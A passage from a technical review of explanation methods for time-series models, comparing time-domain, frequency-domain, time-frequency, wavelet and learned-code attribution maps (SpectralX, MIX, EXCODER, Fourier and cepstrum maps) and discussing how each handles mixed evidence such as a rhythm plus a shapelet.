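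A forecaster that just repeats the last value, $F(x)=x[N-1]$, has a time map with a single non-zero score, at the last step. As with the model that returned only the first sample of a hum, its frequency map can be concentrated on the strongest components of the input, such as the average level and daily cycle of hourly temperatures, which take up about three DFT entries. The product of the two counts is then about 3, but the bound for 500 hours requires at least 500. The forecaster violates the bound even though it ignores the other 499 values and does not detect the daily cycle.

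The stock prices make this explanation more credible. Opening prices have no obvious rhythm, yet with two of the networks, integrated gradients gave violations in every series. A price that drifts slowly around some level would produce these violations if the network mostly copied the latest price. One could test this by changing the daily cycle in the earlier part of a temperature series while keeping the last few values fixed. If the forecast doesn't change, the seasonal peak in the frequency map only describes the input.

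A violation can also come from a faulty attribution map. On FordA with InceptionTime, DeepLIFT produced violations in every series, while all the other explainers except LIME produced none. The same combination failed completely in Rezaei and Liu's deletion tests.

The star data come closer to mixed evidence. The network distinguishes Cepheids, which are pulsating stars, from pairs of stars that eclipse each other. For a Cepheid, the time map covered almost the whole series and the frequency map marked the slowest wave. For an eclipsing pair, the time map marked the two eclipses, and the frequency map had one strongly negative component. When Rezaei and colleagues removed that component, crests resembling a Cepheid's appeared in the signal. They don't report whether the network's prediction changed, which would have been the more direct test.

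### Choosing the sparsest domain

Rezaei and Liu's rule of choosing the domain with the sparsest map works poorly for mixed evidence because it always discards some of that evidence. In the 1,000-step example, their sparsity measure, before the final exponent, is 0.96 for the time map and 0.997 for the frequency map, so the rule would select the frequency map and the user would not learn about the shapelet.

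A frequency map may also be sparse only because the signal is smooth. Rezaei and Liu expected the maps for recordings of hand movements to be sparsest over differences between successive time steps, but the frequency maps were sparser. They suggest this is because only the first few frequencies in those recordings have large enough amplitudes to matter.

Another of their explanation domains is better suited to mixed series. They split a series into components that add up to the original, such as a trend, a seasonal cycle and a remainder, and give each component its own time map. They tested this on simulated series with trends, several seasonal cycles and a zigzag shapelet. DeepLIFT's ordinary time map highlighted the right location, but the other components hid the zigzag's shape. The shape was clearly visible in the second component's map.

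Because the components are added together, the network's gradient is the same for all of them, and gradient-based explainers tend to give them similar scores. To correct this, Rezaei and Liu remove each component in turn, measure how much the network's confidence falls, and multiply that component's scores by the drop. They tested this only on simulated data, since most series in the standard collection they used are short and have no trend or seasonal cycle.

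Kechris and colleagues split a series in a similar way to explain how TimesFM, a forecasting model, continued a growing trend combined with a regular oscillation. For the next step, the attribution map assigned 7.5 units of the forecast to the trend and −1.96 to the oscillation, close to the true values. Further ahead, the forecast was off by 2.14. According to the map, most of that error came from the trend, which the model underestimated by 21%, compared with 5.1% for the oscillation. A map like this doesn't show when anything happened, but it gives each part its own total, so the contribution of one doesn't obscure that of the other.

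### A window between the two

A time-frequency map is a compromise that can keep both features visible. Take the 1,000-step example again and cut the series into windows of $W$ steps that don't overlap. The rhythm occupies one frequency in each of $1000/W$ windows, so each cell gets $W/1000$. If the shapelet falls inside one window, it covers about $W/20$ frequencies and gets $20/W$ per cell. (Both figures combine each frequency with its mirror image.) The two are equally bright when

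$$\frac{W}{1000}=\frac{20}{W}, \qquad W=\sqrt{20\times1000}\approx 141 .$$

With windows of 100 steps, the rhythm appears as a row of ten cells at 0.1 each and the shapelet as a column of about five cells at 0.2 each, so a reader would see both. With windows of 16 steps, the shapelet would be far brighter than the rhythm. The best window length depends on how long the shapelet lasts, which the user may not know.

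*Time is Not Enough* introduced SpectralX, a framework that lets masking-based explainers work in the time-frequency domain. It takes a short-time DFT of the recording, masks some of the cells, transforms the result back to the time domain and runs the classifier on it. The method works with any classifier because it needs only the classifier's outputs.

Some classes in the paper's simulated data need an attribution map with both time and frequency axes. One class has a slow wave in the first 16 steps and a fast wave in the last 16, and another has the same waves in reverse order. A time map marks the same two stretches for both classes, and a frequency map would mark the same two frequencies, so neither shows which wave came first.

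Even there, the best explainer, which combined inserting and deleting cells, had an average precision of only 0.55 and an average recall of 0.49. The answer key ranks cells by signal strength, which needn't match what the classifiers used, so these scores may understate how well the explainers did.

On nine real datasets, deleting the most important time-frequency cell lowered the class probability by 0.154 with the combined method, and deleting the most important 16-step segment lowered it by 0.147. This is a tie, because differences between the three classifiers were many times larger than that gap. As the paper argues, a tie still slightly favours the time-frequency map, because masking a cell removes only one frequency range, while masking a segment removes every frequency in it.

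The paper also reports that time-frequency maps were more stable under noise than time-domain maps, with 72% of the top features unchanged compared with 57%. However, the noise was added to the raw series in one test and to the spectrogram in the other, so the tests weren't equally hard.

The user study can't show which domain is better either, because all four explanations came from the time-frequency domain. Twenty graduate students ranked the four explainers on 19 classes, and 46.6% of the rankings put the combined method first, compared with 22.9% each for LIME and SHAP. The display was a good idea, though. It showed the series with and without the marked cell, so participants could see what the cell contributed to the waveform without reading a spectrogram.

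SpectralX's windows were only 16 steps long in most experiments. At 1,000 samples per second, that puts neighbouring frequencies 62.5 Hz apart, and a 50 Hz hum would blur into the constant component.

### Views at several scales

MIX, by Tran and colleagues, avoids committing to one window length. It uses the Haar wavelet transform to make several versions of a series, called views, which separate coarse changes from fine ones. It then proceeds in three phases, which Tran and colleagues describe as follows:

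1. Explain each view separately with integrated gradients, and add up the scores within overlapping segments.
2. Take the view with the best explanation and use its top segments to refine the explanations of the other views.
3. Pick the most important segments from all the views, one at a time, and map them back to the view that the user prefers.

In one simulated example, noise hid the important features in the raw series, but MIX found them among the finest details. On a heartbeat recording, MIX combined segments from several scales. Tran and colleagues compared MIX with SpectralX and two other explainers on 11 datasets and three kinds of network. MIX was the most faithful in 24 of the 33 combinations of dataset and network, and the most robust in 27. The researchers conclude that no single view is always best.

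MIX is probably better at finding events of different lengths than at identifying a rhythm. Each level of Haar details covers roughly an octave, so at 1,000 samples per second, hums at 35 and 50 Hz would fall mostly in the same level. The map would therefore suggest the right range of frequencies but not the exact frequency. A steady hum at either frequency would also spread over all the coefficients in that level, about 62 for a 1,000-step series.

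*EXCODER* replaces the series with a sequence of learned codes, each of which stands for a 25-step segment. Training includes an "unknown" code, which explainers can use to represent missing evidence. But the classifier has to be trained on the codes, so the method can't explain a network that is already in use.

The codes also remain tied to segments of time. A 1,000-step series becomes 40 codes. If a steady rhythm and a 20-step shapelet had the same total attribution, the rhythm's would be spread over all 40 codes, at about 0.025 each, while the shapelet's would fall on one or two. Each shapelet code would then score at least 20 times higher, so most of the original problem remains. A reader might still recognise the rhythm if the same few codes kept recurring.

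Explanations based on codes weren't consistently more faithful than those based on the raw series. The paper measured faithfulness by how much more performance fell when it deleted the marked parts instead of random ones. Learned codes gave the best result on machine vibrations (0.08), but networks trained on the raw series did best on heartbeats (0.21) and welding data (0.25). Different explainers agreed more closely on the codes, perhaps partly because codes have far fewer entries.

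### Five datasets, several winners

The broadest recent comparison of domains is the one in which Kechris and colleagues tested their Fourier maps against TIMING. It also covers the cepstrum and a fifth dataset, on physical activity. Each cell gives the score when an average replaces the marked features, followed by the score when zeros do, and higher is better:

| Dataset | Time steps (TIMING) | Fourier | Cepstrum |
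|---|---|---|---|
| Physical activity (PAM) | 0.463, 0.602 | 0.207, 0.624 | 1.183, 1.230 |
| Boiler | 1.259, 1.578 | 1.233, 1.335 | 1.246, 1.665 |
| Epilepsy | 0.057, 0.060 | 0.141, 0.144 | 0.795, 0.712 |
| Chip manufacturing (Wafer) | 0.674, 0.674 | 0.772, 0.772 | 0.244, 0.647 |
| Freezer | 0.409, 0.409 | 0.252, 0.252 | 0.646, 0.726 |

The cepstrum leads on three datasets and Fourier on one. On the boiler data, the cepstrum leads with zeros and the time map leads with averages, but the time map's lead (1.259 against 1.246) is well within the standard errors of about 0.06.

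The best-scoring domain varies, which Kechris and colleagues take as support for choosing the domain to suit the task. The table is consistent with that, but the scores also depend heavily on the replacement value. On the activity data, the Fourier score triples when the replacement values are zeros instead of averages, which changes its order relative to the time map. The cepstrum's large leads are also hard to interpret, because changing one cepstral coefficient alters the logarithm of the whole spectrum and so may disturb a recording more than deleting one frequency or one time step. A row for random cepstral coefficients would show how much of the lead is due to the map.

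These scores also can't show whether the choice of domain has left one of two features out of the map. A map that marks only the rhythm can score well if deleting the rhythm is enough to change the output.

The frequency map for the forecaster that repeats the last value could have a neat peak at one cycle per day, which is the kind of clean-looking but misleading map that Kechris and colleagues warn about. They suggest combining transforms, for instance by separating the sources in a brain recording and then mapping each source over frequency, but leave this and choosing a domain automatically to future work.
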